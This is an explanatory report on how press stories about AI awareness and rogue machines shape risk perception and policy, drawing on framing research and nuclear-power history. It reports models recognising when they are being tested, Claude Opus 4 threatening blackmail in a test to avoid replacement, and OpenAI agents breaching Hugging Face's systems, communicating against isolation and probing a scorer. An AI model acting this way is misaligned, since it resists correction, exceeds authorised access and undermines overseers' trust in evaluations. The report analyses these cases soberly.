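# Public narratives about AI awareness: their effects on risk perception, policy and research, and how to communicate responsibly

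## What AI awareness means and how a story could change policy

Public narratives about AI awareness are the stories that newspapers, films, companies and politicians tell about machines that know what they are, or that turn against the people who built them. Examples include a film about a computer that refuses to be switched off and a news report about a chatbot that guessed it was taking a test. Researchers in communication, psychology and political science study whether such stories change what people believe about AI, how much they fear it and which laws they want. The stories may also affect which problems AI researchers choose and the text from which new models learn.

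In everyday speech, "aware", "conscious", "sentient" and "autonomous" mean nearly the same thing, and a headline writer can swap one for another without anyone noticing. But researchers use them for different properties, and the evidence for each is very different.

### Consciousness, sentience, autonomy and awareness

A system is conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Nobody knows whether an AI system could be conscious. Comșa (2026) argues in *AI and Consciousness* that no currently available method could settle the question. Neuroscientists have several rival theories of consciousness in humans, and two of them can imply opposite conclusions about the same machine. Asking the machine doesn't help either, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their inner lives, and developers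 then train the models further on how to answer questions about themselves. Comșa attributes a flat denial of consciousness by Google's Gemini 3 Flash to that later training. A claim to be conscious would be no better as evidence. Most experts doubt that present systems are conscious and are less sure about future ones.

Sentience is the capacity to feel, including pleasure and pain. It matters morally because anything that can suffer can be mistreated. Psychologists often sort people's impressions of a mind along two dimensions, experience (it feels things) and agency (it plans and acts). People usually associate sentience with experience, but according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), believing a machine is sentient can also make them see it as having more agency, particularly the capacity to do harm. A sympathetic story about a suffering robot could therefore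 also make people afraid of it.

Autonomy is the capacity to act and set goals without step-by-step human direction. A program that runs overnight, finding and fixing software bugs, has considerable autonomy, but its work doesn't require it to feel anything.

AI awareness, finally, is a system's measurable ability to represent and use facts about itself, others and its situation. It does not imply experience. This is the sense that Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, a review of the research on language models, set apart from consciousness. They divide it into four kinds:

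- Metacognition is the ability to monitor and adjust one's own processing. A model that works through a maths problem, finds a mistake in its third line and corrects it is doing this.
- Self-awareness covers facts about oneself, including the limits of one's knowledge. A chatbot has some of it if it can give its own name and maker correctly, or recognise that it cannot answer a question.
- Social awareness is the ability to model what others know, want and expect. If Alice hides a toy and Bob moves it while she is away, a model with this ability predicts that Alice will look in the old place.
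- Situational awareness concerns the surroundings. A self-driving car that tracks the vehicles around it and predicts a hazard has it.

Each of these can be scored. One test measured whether models could tell which questions they could answer. GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time, and people were right 84.9% of the time. GPT-4 also solved about 75% of a set of puzzles like the one about Alice, roughly the level of a six-year-old, though it did much worse on puzzles about what one person thinks another person thinks. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these scores are useful as examples of measurement but are weak evidence about today's models.

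A table in the review shows that the scale does not track experience. Li and colleagues rate autonomous vehicles "high" on situational awareness and human infants "low", which does not mean that the car has a richer inner life. The review does not always keep to this distinction, and in places it describes its subject as "consciousness-like phenomena". Some researchers also doubt that the test results reflect any self-monitoring, and suspect they come from skilled pattern-matching on text.

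"AI awareness" can also mean people's knowledge of AI, as when a company sends its staff on an AI awareness course. Li and colleagues plot Google searches for "AI awareness" and "AI consciousness" from May 2020 to May 2025. Searches for "AI awareness" climb from late 2023 and eventually overtake those for "AI consciousness", which they read as growing public interest in the functional side of machine cognition. But the rise began about a year after the release of ChatGPT, when many employers and schools wanted to teach people about AI. Search counts cannot separate people looking for a course from people wondering about machine minds, so the curve cannot show interest in machine awareness.

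Anthropomorphism is describing or treating a non-human thing as if it had human traits, and mind attribution is judging that something thinks or feels. People can anthropomorphise a thing without attributing a mind to it, as many drivers do when they swear at their cars.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a form of situational awareness in which a model recognises that someone is testing it. Developers care about it because a safety test is poor evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model can tell it is being tested and acts differently. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run.

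Such a percentage means different things depending on how awareness was measured. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, uses two methods. For unprompted awareness, the researchers count how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning or answers. For prompted awareness, they ask the model to distinguish test material from material taken from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that counting mentions gives only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Models that do not write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, yet they do not obviously behave as though unaware. A rise in a rate based on mentions may therefore partly reflect a model writing out more of its reasoning.

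The 20.6% figure also doesn't show whether a model has experiences. Telling a test from a real conversation is a sorting task, and tests are often recognizable by their contrived scenarios and improbably high stakes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for this distinction inside six models with a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. In every model, the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer, where the score is the chance that it ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one and guessing would give 0.5. Such an internal signal is equally compatible with the model having experiences and with its having none.

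A model can recognise a test without scheming against it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats whether a model detects a test and whether it changes its safety-relevant behaviour as separate questions, and warns that safety claims can mislead if they do not specify which was measured. The term "rogue AI" needs similar care. It is press shorthand for a system that acts outside what its operators authorised, and does not indicate anything about motive or experience.

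Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported evaluation awareness in their own models, though they measured it differently. "AI-awareness era" is a convenient label for this period, in which developers report functional awareness while the question of consciousness remains unresolved. The label is not a finding, since no one has discovered that machines became aware at a particular date.

### Frames and framing effects

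A frame is a way of presenting an issue that highlights some of its features and so suggests a judgement. A framing effect is a change in opinion that a frame causes. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) distinguishes two types of frame that work differently.

Equivalence frames state the same fact in different words. A reporter could write that a model showed evaluation awareness in 20.6% of cases, or that it showed none in 79.4%. Emphasis frames make different facts prominent. One article on the same result might focus on how hard it is to design a good safety test, and another on the possibility that a model hides what it would do in real use. Almost every story about aware or rogue machines uses emphasis frames. Brugman describes a review of political framing experiments in which about nine in ten frames were also of this type.

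This makes results hard to interpret, because readers of two emphasis frames have received different information, and a difference in their opinions may be ordinary learning. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, objected that a definition this broad covers most persuasion and leaves "framing" with little to explain. Defenders of emphasis frames answer that politicians and journalists choose which aspects to stress, so experiments that do the same are more realistic. They add that even equivalence frames convey information, because a speaker who reports that a third of voters oppose a policy hints at their own view. For stories about AI, the defenders seem right about what to study, but experiments with emphasis frames often cannot show whether tone or content caused the effect.

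Two related ideas are agenda-setting and cultivation. Agenda-setting is the tendency of audiences to think an issue is important when the media cover it a lot, whatever the coverage says. Cultivation is the gradual shaping of people's picture of the world by long exposure to television and its recurring stories. *Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) found a small but fairly steady cultivation effect across 406 samples.

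### How big is an effect?

Framing experiments use different scales, so researchers often compare their results with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average.

A real case makes the arithmetic clear. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, gave American adults facts about four social problems in either positive or negative wording. Some respondents learned, for instance, that 80% of Americans live close enough to a hospital for adequate emergency care, and others that 20% live too far away. Asked how worried they were on a scale from 1 to 7, people averaged 3.45 after the positive wording and 3.92 after the negative. The gap is 0.47 points. Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so

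d = (3.92 − 3.45) / 1.8 ≈ 0.26.

An effect size of 0.26 is small by the usual rule of thumb, which treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If answers follow a bell curve and one person is drawn at random from each group, the person who read the negative wording will be the more worried about 57% of the time, against 50% if the wording made no difference. The result was still highly statistically significant, because with nearly 1,800 respondents even a small gap is unlikely to be chance. Press reports on such studies often confuse statistical significance with the size of the effect.

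### Four links from story to law

The claim that stories about aware machines change policy is really four claims in a row, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Story to belief about AI. People who meet the story come to think differently about what AI is or can do, for example by attributing a mind to it.
2. Belief to risk perception. The new belief changes how likely and how serious they judge the danger to be, whatever its measured size.
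3. Risk perception to policy preference. People who see more danger want something done about it, such as a ban, a licence or a safety test.
4. Preference to law. Legislators act on what the public wants.

Much of the evidence on beliefs, fears and preferences comes from vignette experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read different short descriptions and then answer the same questions. Random assignment is their strength because it means the groups differ only by chance before they read. A study that measures only worry, though, provides no evidence about policy. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), whose experiments separate autonomy from sentience, measures perceived harm and support for bans with separate sets of questions, so the results for the two can at least differ.

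People can become more worried about a problem without becoming much more supportive of government action on it. Sahn and colleagues found that negative wording made people angrier and more worried and led them to call the problems more serious. It had a smaller effect on the priority they wanted government to give the problems, raising it by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. A separate set of respondents read the same facts followed by a proposed remedy priced at about $10 billion a year, with the problem and remedy both described in either positive or negative terms. Support for the remedy was almost identical under both wordings on all four issues. The experiment did not concern AI, and the price and other details of the proposals may have outweighed the effect of the wording. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat greater worry as greater demand for regulation.

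Even when every link holds, the effect can shrink along the way. Suppose a film raises belief in machine minds by 0.5 standard deviations, each standard deviation of belief raises perceived risk by 0.3 standard deviations, and perceived risk raises support for regulation at the same rate. If the film affects policy views in no other way, support rises by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 standard deviations, which is too small for most surveys to detect.

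The step from preference to law is the hardest to test because researchers cannot randomly assign legislatures to different news coverage. They have to rely on the record of what a bill contains, what its sponsors said and what came before it. A legislature concerned with machine minds might, for example, act on legal personhood, the status that lets people and companies hold legal rights and duties. But a legislator can respond to the film directly, without any change in public opinion. The public can also influence the media. Scheufele and Tewksbury cite research in which the public's own framing of a politically charged issue substantially influenced the news, so a story and a law that appear in the same year may both have followed from a worry that people already had.

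## How the press has told stories of self-aware and rogue machines

Content analyses suggest that stories about machine minds, or about machines escaping control, are a small part of AI news. Business and the economy get far more space. In these studies, researchers collect articles by a fixed rule, label each one for features such as tone or topic, and count the labels. The counts are a better guide to what the press normally prints than famous headlines, because people remember the strange ones.

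### Three decades of the *New York Times*

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three online workers to rate each one on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic. The workers also marked which hopes and concerns from a fixed list the paragraph expressed. One concern on the list was loss of control, illustrated by the film *Ex Machina*.

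Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period. Coverage fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, with increases in both optimistic and pessimistic articles. The share of AI articles that discussed loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level.

The tripling started from a low base, since the workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years. A mention counted if even one worker marked it. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, and found that about one in five flagged paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two workers to mark a paragraph removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. The one-worker rule probably inflates the number of loss-of-control articles, but it can't easily explain the rise because it applied to every year.

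Some of the alarm came from AI researchers. A 2009 article in the sample reported that computer scientists were debating limits on research that might lead to loss of human control. Horvitz had co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI, and a front-page story about its meeting appeared shortly before coverage began to rise sharply. Fast and Horvitz mention both the story and advances in neural networks but say the cause of the rise is unclear.

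The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 other early studies, most of which also found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI as an economic subject.

### Coverage since ChatGPT

Recent researchers have replaced most of the human readers with language models, which lets them label far more text. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to infer the moral of each story, meaning the lesson it seems to teach. Their sample had 8,924 articles about AI from twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, dated January 2022 to September 2024, plus 4,000 articles that turned up in the same search but were mainly about something else. For each article, the models wrote a one-sentence moral, reduced it to two or three keywords and rated the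 tone. Human checkers judged GPT-4o's keywords at least moderately relevant for 96% of a sample of articles, and Gemini's for 82%, although the two models' lists of the most common keywords overlapped only partly.

Words like "skepticism", "risk" and "greed" were more common in North American stories about AI, while "progress" and "cooperation" were more common in stories from elsewhere. But North American articles about AI were less likely to have a negative tone than articles on other topics, with estimated chances of 33.1% and 40.8% respectively. This suggests that the difference in wording doesn't reflect an unusual fear of AI among North American journalists.

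Piper and Pearman also found that North American AI stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5.0 points after they adjusted for tone. This second result is weaker evidence, because worry about AI could make an article negative, and adjusting for tone would then remove part of the difference being measured. The comparison with other news doesn't have that problem.

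*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined the harms described in 31,252 freely readable online articles from January 2022 to October 2024. GPT-4o summarised every harm it found, producing 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles in six countries: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It then sorted the harms into seven categories. On 300 harms that the researchers had sorted by hand, it scored 0.90 on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1.

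The category closest to rogue machines covers safety failures and limitations of AI systems. It appeared in 20.0% of the American articles that described a harm and 21.4% of the Israeli ones, the two highest shares of any country. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 37.3% of the American articles. The share about rogue machines was smaller than 20%, because the category also includes systems that simply work badly.

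Allaham and colleagues found that American outlets used that category differently depending on their politics. Left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with crude, easily broken guardrails, while right-leaning ones wrote about human extinction and loss of control over civilisation. The researchers give examples of this contrast but do not measure how common it is. Right-leaning outlets also supplied only 5.8% of the American articles, and paywalls kept many newspapers out of the sample. The contrast is worth testing on a fuller sample before anyone relies on it.

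The most recent figures come from CARMA, a media-measurement firm that advises companies on their reputations. Its *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) analysed 6,006 articles published in 45 national markets between January and June 2026. The share of positive articles fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, while the share of negative ones rose from 13% to 28%. AI operating beyond human oversight was the leading risk in 2025 coverage, but cybercrime and misinformation overtook it in early 2026. AI operating beyond human oversight made up 13% of the reasons the articles gave for distrusting AI, compared with 20% for job losses.

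CARMA's report does not explain how the firm coded the articles or whether anyone checked the coding. Its comparison between years is also weak. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) shows that the 2025 baseline came from 12,000 articles in 37 markets, so a different mix of countries could account for some of the darker tone. The 2026 sample also ends in June, just before the year's most serious incident.

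Chief executives and other senior managers made up 55% of the leading commentators in Sanchis's sample, and chief executives were the most positive group. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three American dailies, found that coverage was cautious overall but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI* (2026) found that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* most often discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy.

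### Sentences that give a chatbot a mind

An article about office software can describe the software as if it thinks. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse*, compared news about big data with news about generative AI and found a "Human-Like" frame only in the news about generative AI. The finding does not show how common the frame is.

The best evidence on how the press presents language models as agents is *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026), which examined 18,032 articles from 15 English-language outlets between 2022 and 2024. According to an independent online summary of the study, 1,631 of the articles were mainly about large language models. Software found 2,188 sentences in which a language model was the grammatical subject, and human coders then read them to identify agentic and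 mentalistic sentences. An agentic sentence presents the model as doing something, as in "ChatGPT wrote the essay". A mentalistic sentence also presents it as having a mind, as in "ChatGPT knows what you want".

Agentic wording, which describes what a chatbot does, appeared in 45.5% of the articles about language models. Explicitly mentalistic wording, which describes what a chatbot thinks, appeared in 8.8% (about 144 articles, or 0.8% of the whole collection). The coders found no sentences that attributed feelings to a model, but the search would miss a sentence like "an engineer claims to have found sentience in a chatbot", where the engineer is the subject.

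Writers also describe chatbots in human terms for different reasons. Critics who call a chatbot a "bullshitter" give it a human vice to attack the product, while other writers use mental verbs as shorthand or repeat a company's own description. However, only about 6% of the sentences with a language model as subject denied that it had agency, so readers rarely saw an explicit correction.

News headlines may make AI sound more human than the articles do. *AnthroScore* (2024) measures anthropomorphism by hiding the name of an AI system in a sentence and having a language model estimate how well "he" or "she" would fit the gap compared with "it". News headlines scored higher than the abstracts of research papers, even when the comparison included only papers that the news articles cited. Headlines that made AI sound human typically used verbs such as "say", "hire" and "fool". But headlines have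 to be short and reach lay readers, so the comparison cannot show that anyone was trying to mislead.

### Five episodes

Famous cases can't show how common this coverage is, but they show how the press turns particular facts into headlines. The table has one headline each from the *New York Times*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post*, the BBC and the news agency AFP.

| Episode | What happened | How a headline told it | What the headline left out |
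|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 1958 | A program learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right | *New York Times*: "New Navy Device Learns By Doing" | How simple the task was |
| Facebook's bots, 2017 | Two programs practising negotiation drifted into garbled English | *Independent*: "robots shut down after they start talking to each other in their own language" | The training did not reward proper English, and researchers simply changed the set-up |
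| LaMDA, 2022 | A Google engineer concluded that a chatbot was sentient | *Washington Post*: "The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life" | Google had reviewed his claim and rejected it |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | In a test, a model threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being replaced | BBC: "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed" | Anthropic had made up the company, the engineer and the affair |
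| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems | AFP: "Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report" | The agents were OpenAI's, were taking a test, and seemed to be after information about its scoring |

The perceptron was an early neural network designed by Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. The US Navy, which funded the work, demonstrated the perceptron to reporters in July 1958 on a general-purpose IBM computer. The *Times* gave its article a mild headline but reported in the first sentence that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". The claim came from the Navy, and Rosenblatt himself compared the device to a human brain. He later complained about a headline in a Tulsa newspaper that called the perceptron a "Frankenstein Monster". Keyword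 searches can miss stories like these, since the first mention of AI in the *Times* abstracts that Fast and Horvitz collected dates from 1977.

Facebook's researchers trained two bots to divide up a set of hats, balls and books. The bots first learned from human conversations, then practised against each other, with a reward for getting a good deal. Nothing rewarded them for keeping to normal English, so they began producing strings of repeated words. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they held one of the two fixed while the other learned, which kept the language closer to English. They published the work in June 2017, and about six weeks later newspapers were reporting that Facebook had shut down robots with a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. Headlines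 added more to the facts in this episode than in the other four.

The *Washington Post* headline about LaMDA, a Google chatbot, accurately attributes the belief that the machine was alive to a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine. But a reader who saw only the headline would not learn that the company's reviewers disagreed. Lemoine's main evidence was a set of conversations in which LaMDA said it was sentient. He had already assumed that it was in one of his questions, and he had edited the published transcript together from several sessions. As Comșa argues, a model's claim to be conscious is poor evidence in any case.

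Anthropic published the blackmail result itself, in the safety report that accompanied Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that a new system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In a version where the replacement shared its values, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave it little choice except blackmail or accepting replacement. When it had more options, it usually tried milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% rate applies to one contrived situation and is weak evidence of how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. But the model did produce the threats, and developers run such tests to find out what a model might do, so "it was only a test" is an incomplete answer to the story.

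In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into real systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its own account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in August. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a separate investigation that month. It reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that the agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI's set-up was supposed to keep them apart.

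METR also looked at why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This is the goal that best explains what the agents did and wrote. It does not imply that they wanted anything in the way a person does, or felt hostile towards Hugging Face. *Fortune*'s term "rogue AI" was a fair description of an attack that OpenAI had not authorised, but a headline about machines turning on humanity would have been wrong.

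An alarming story can therefore be accurate. AFP's headline sounds more like science fiction than the *Independent*'s 2017 headline, but it was much closer to the facts. To judge such a story, readers could first check whether the event happened in the real world, happened in a test or was only predicted.

The press supplied most of the drama in only one of the five cases, the Facebook story. Other sources made the striking claims in at least three of the others. The Navy predicted that the perceptron would be conscious, a Google employee declared LaMDA sentient, and Anthropic published the blackmail findings.

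### Sorting headlines by valence, effectiveness and trajectory

In *VET* (2026), Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, sorts claims about AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory. Valence is how good or bad a text makes AI look, including any good or bad intentions it attributes to the AI. Effectiveness is how well AI is portrayed as working. Trajectory is how fast AI will improve, spread and affect people's lives, according to the text. Morris uses combinations of the three to describe the four narratives she thinks are most prominent in the United States.

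| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | High | Fast |
| Doom | Negative | High | Fast |
| Denial | Negative | Low | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

Morris's example of headlines shifting a message is the 2023 statement in which many scientists and executives called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement gave no date. She argues that some signatories were thinking of a small risk over a long period, but that headlines implied extinction might be near, turning what she calls an unspecified trajectory into a fast one.

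AFP's headline about the 700 agents has negative valence and high effectiveness, since it describes many agents successfully working together. It is closest to Doom but gives no trajectory. Sanchis lists "The World Government Summit explores the role of artificial intelligence in global growth" as a positive headline. It implies that AI works well enough to affect the world economy. It also gives no trajectory, so it could fit either Hype or Normalcy, depending on the timeline the article gives for that growth.

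Both headlines show that readers often need the article itself to finish classifying a story. The AFP example also shows that a report can be close to Doom without being exaggerated. Morris thinks each of the four narratives distorts something, and after sorting them she tests their claims against evidence. Readers who don't check the evidence could dismiss a true story because it is labeled "Doom".

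The framework is also weak for stories about machine minds because claims that AI is conscious appear in both Hype and Doom, so readers can tell little from the label about whether a text makes such a claim. VET doesn't distinguish between an event, a test and a prediction, which was the distinction readers most needed in the five episodes. Morris worked from selected examples and did not have independent coders apply VET to a sample of headlines, so nobody knows yet how often two readers would agree.

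### Do "self-aware" headlines pay?

A common explanation for these stories is that they attract readers and so make money. Morris argues that traditional and social media amplify extreme and negative narratives, and suggests this is why Normalcy gets less attention. Her hypothesis is reasonable, but the studies she cites for it are about news and social media in general.

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson and colleagues (2023) measured how negative words in headlines affect clicks. They used records from Upworthy, a website that showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by about 2.3%, or roughly two extra clicks for every 100. Words expressing fear slightly lowered the rate. The stories were not about AI, but if the same pattern held for AI coverage, a gloomy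 headline would draw slightly more clicks and a frightening one might draw no more than usual.

Content analyses give mixed hints about whether news outlets describe machines in human terms to attract clicks. *AnthroScore* found high scores for headlines, which fits the idea that such wording draws readers. In Nguyen and Wischnewski's sample, however, mentalistic wording was unusually common at the *New York Times*, the *Straits Times* and AFP. AFP sells its reports to other news organisations and depends less directly on readers' clicks, so it would be unlikely to stand out if clicks were the main cause.

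A proper experiment would randomly assign readers to see one of two headlines for the same article, one saying that a model recognised a test and the other calling the model self-aware, and then compare clicks and subscriptions. None of these studies did that, so it is only a guess that "self-aware" headlines make more money, and it would be unfair to accuse a particular newspaper of using them for that reason.

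### Published stories and readers' beliefs

Fast and Horvitz put "public perception" in their title, although they mainly studied one newspaper. To check whether the newspaper reflected public perception, they trained a program on the labelled *Times* paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Talk of losing control rose on Reddit much as it had in the *Times*. But Reddit users are not typical of the public, and some of them were probably discussing the same news stories.

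CARMA's report gives a reason not to infer public opinion from press coverage. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of emotional signals in coverage that expressed trust fell from 35% to 26%, while the share of survey respondents who named trust as their strongest feeling about AI rose from 28% to 33%. The 2026 survey reached 6,300 people in 19 countries. The two measures are only roughly comparable, but they moved in opposite directions. Sanchis suggests that everyday use of AI may be shaping opinion alongside the headlines.

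Article counts also weight every article equally, although one story about a living chatbot may reach millions of people and a hundred reports on office software may reach very few. Content analysis can establish what outlets published, but not who read it, who believed it or whether it changed anyone's mind.

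## What nuclear power, gene technology and climate change show about framing

Since the 1970s researchers have studied why people fear some technologies more than others, first with nuclear power and later with gene technology, nanotechnology and climate change. Many ran experiments or surveys, which show that framing changes opinions, most clearly when people hear only one side. The effect shrinks when people hear both sides, and framing changes behavior much less than opinions.

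### Dread and unfamiliarity

The American psychologist Paul Slovic helped to found the study of how ordinary people judge risk. His article *Perception of Risk* (1987) compares how several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, both put nuclear power first. Risk experts put it 20th and motor vehicles first. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year. Lay people ranked nuclear power as very risky even though they guessed that it killed few people in an average year, so ignorance of the death toll doesn't explain the difference.

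To find out what else people had in mind, Slovic and his colleagues asked them to rate hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether scientists understand the danger. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds ratings that rise and fall together, to condense more than 50,000 ratings into a few dimensions.

The two most important factors in Slovic's work on risk perception were dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a hazard when it seems uncontrollable, fatal and capable of killing many at once, and when the people at risk are not the ones who benefit. A hazard is unfamiliar, or "unknown" in Slovic's term, when it is new, invisible, slow to do harm and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both factors, and gene technology was among the most unfamiliar hazards.

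Dread was the better predictor of support for regulation. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more people wanted strict regulation to reduce it. But Slovic compared average ratings of different hazards. Those averages can explain why nuclear power worries the public more than bicycles do. They are much less useful for explaining why one person fears nuclear power and a neighbour doesn't, and they cannot show that making someone feel more dread will make that person want a new law.

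A story about a machine that escapes its makers describes a danger that is uncontrollable, catastrophic and new. If Slovic's pattern holds for AI, people who believe such a story are likely to judge the risk to be high even when nobody has been hurt.

### Social amplification of risk

Slovic also worked on a theory of how fear spreads through a society. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why an event that experts consider minor can cause great public concern and heavy economic losses. It borrows the idea of amplification from communications theory, in which each transmitter along a line strengthens some parts of a message, weakens others and passes on the altered version.

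The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, is one of the framework's main examples and fits each of its steps.

1. **Event.** In March 1979 a reactor lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Kasperson and colleagues judged that the radioactivity it released was unlikely to kill anyone.
2. **Signal.** People treat news of an event as evidence about dangers still to come. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a reactor can imply that nobody fully understands or controls the technology, and that worse may follow.
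3. **Amplifying stations.** Scientists, regulators, journalists, campaigners and friends select information, interpret it and pass it on. At Three Mile Island, a report spread that a bubble of hydrogen inside the reactor could explode within two days. The warning came from officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and it was mistaken, because the reactor held too little oxygen for an explosion.
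4. **Public response.** People judge the information with mental shortcuts, by their own values and in conversation with others. The governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. Many more people left than his advice covered.
5. **Secondary effects.** The accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and more opposition to nuclear power. Kasperson and colleagues suggest that it may also have increased concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

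People then react to the secondary effects, so the consequences can spread to other companies, industries and countries. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French producers at first welcomed their rival's trouble, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who had made it. Similarly, customers who read about one company's rogue AI might lose trust in every company's products.

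A public reaction can change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks. Kasperson and colleagues point out that shutting down and restarting are by far the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

Social processes can also make a risk seem smaller, an effect Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. In the 1980s the public showed little concern about radon gas in homes or driving without a seat belt, although both dangers were serious and well documented.

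In the framework, four features of information make amplification more likely: a large volume of coverage, open disagreement among experts, drama and strong symbols. Three Mile Island had all four. Twelve days before the accident, cinemas began showing *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant. The film gave audiences a vivid picture of what might be happening in Pennsylvania, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the accident.

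Experts can filter information before any journalist sees it. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide amid intense public concern about contaminated food and water. The agency concentrated on food and water, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. As a result, journalists and politicians heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but nothing about exposure through the air from petrol.

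The framework is loose as an explanation. Kasperson and colleagues called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict which events cause controversy. Kasperson still described it as a conceptual framework in 2012, in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*. An analyst who already knows that an event caused an outcry can always find some station that amplified it. Kasperson and colleagues also deny that there is a "true" risk that society distorts, yet they start from the gap between public concern and expert assessment.

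The list of secondary effects has a similar problem. American utilities had begun to cancel planned reactors before 1979, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast. The accident worsened the industry's troubles, but a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate its effect.

Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested part of this process experimentally. They gave people balanced information about a topic that inspires either high or low dread, then had them pass messages along a chain. The messages became more negative along the chain, especially on the high-dread topic. Showing the original information to some people later in the chain did not remove this bias. The results suggest that dread affects what people repeat as well as how they feel, which links Slovic's work to the amplification framework.

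### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

The same kind of accident can receive very different coverage. The partial meltdown at the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966 attracted little national attention, but the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 dominated the news.

*Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (Gamson and Modigliani, 1989) helps explain the difference. It traces how television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns had presented nuclear power since 1945, and groups the material into "packages", each made up of a central frame and the slogans, images and arguments that go with it. In the 1950s and 1960s, the package that presented nuclear power as technological progress had almost no competition. A journalist in 1966 had no ready-made story in which a reactor accident was a sign of a larger problem.

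By 1979 such stories included the "runaway" package, in which people have created a force they can no longer control, much like the rogue-machine story about AI. Another was "public accountability", which blames companies and the officials who are supposed to supervise them. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, these two became the main ways of interpreting Three Mile Island. *Time* magazine put the reactor on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare", and journalists then looked for construction faults and bad management at other plants. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster strengthened both frames.

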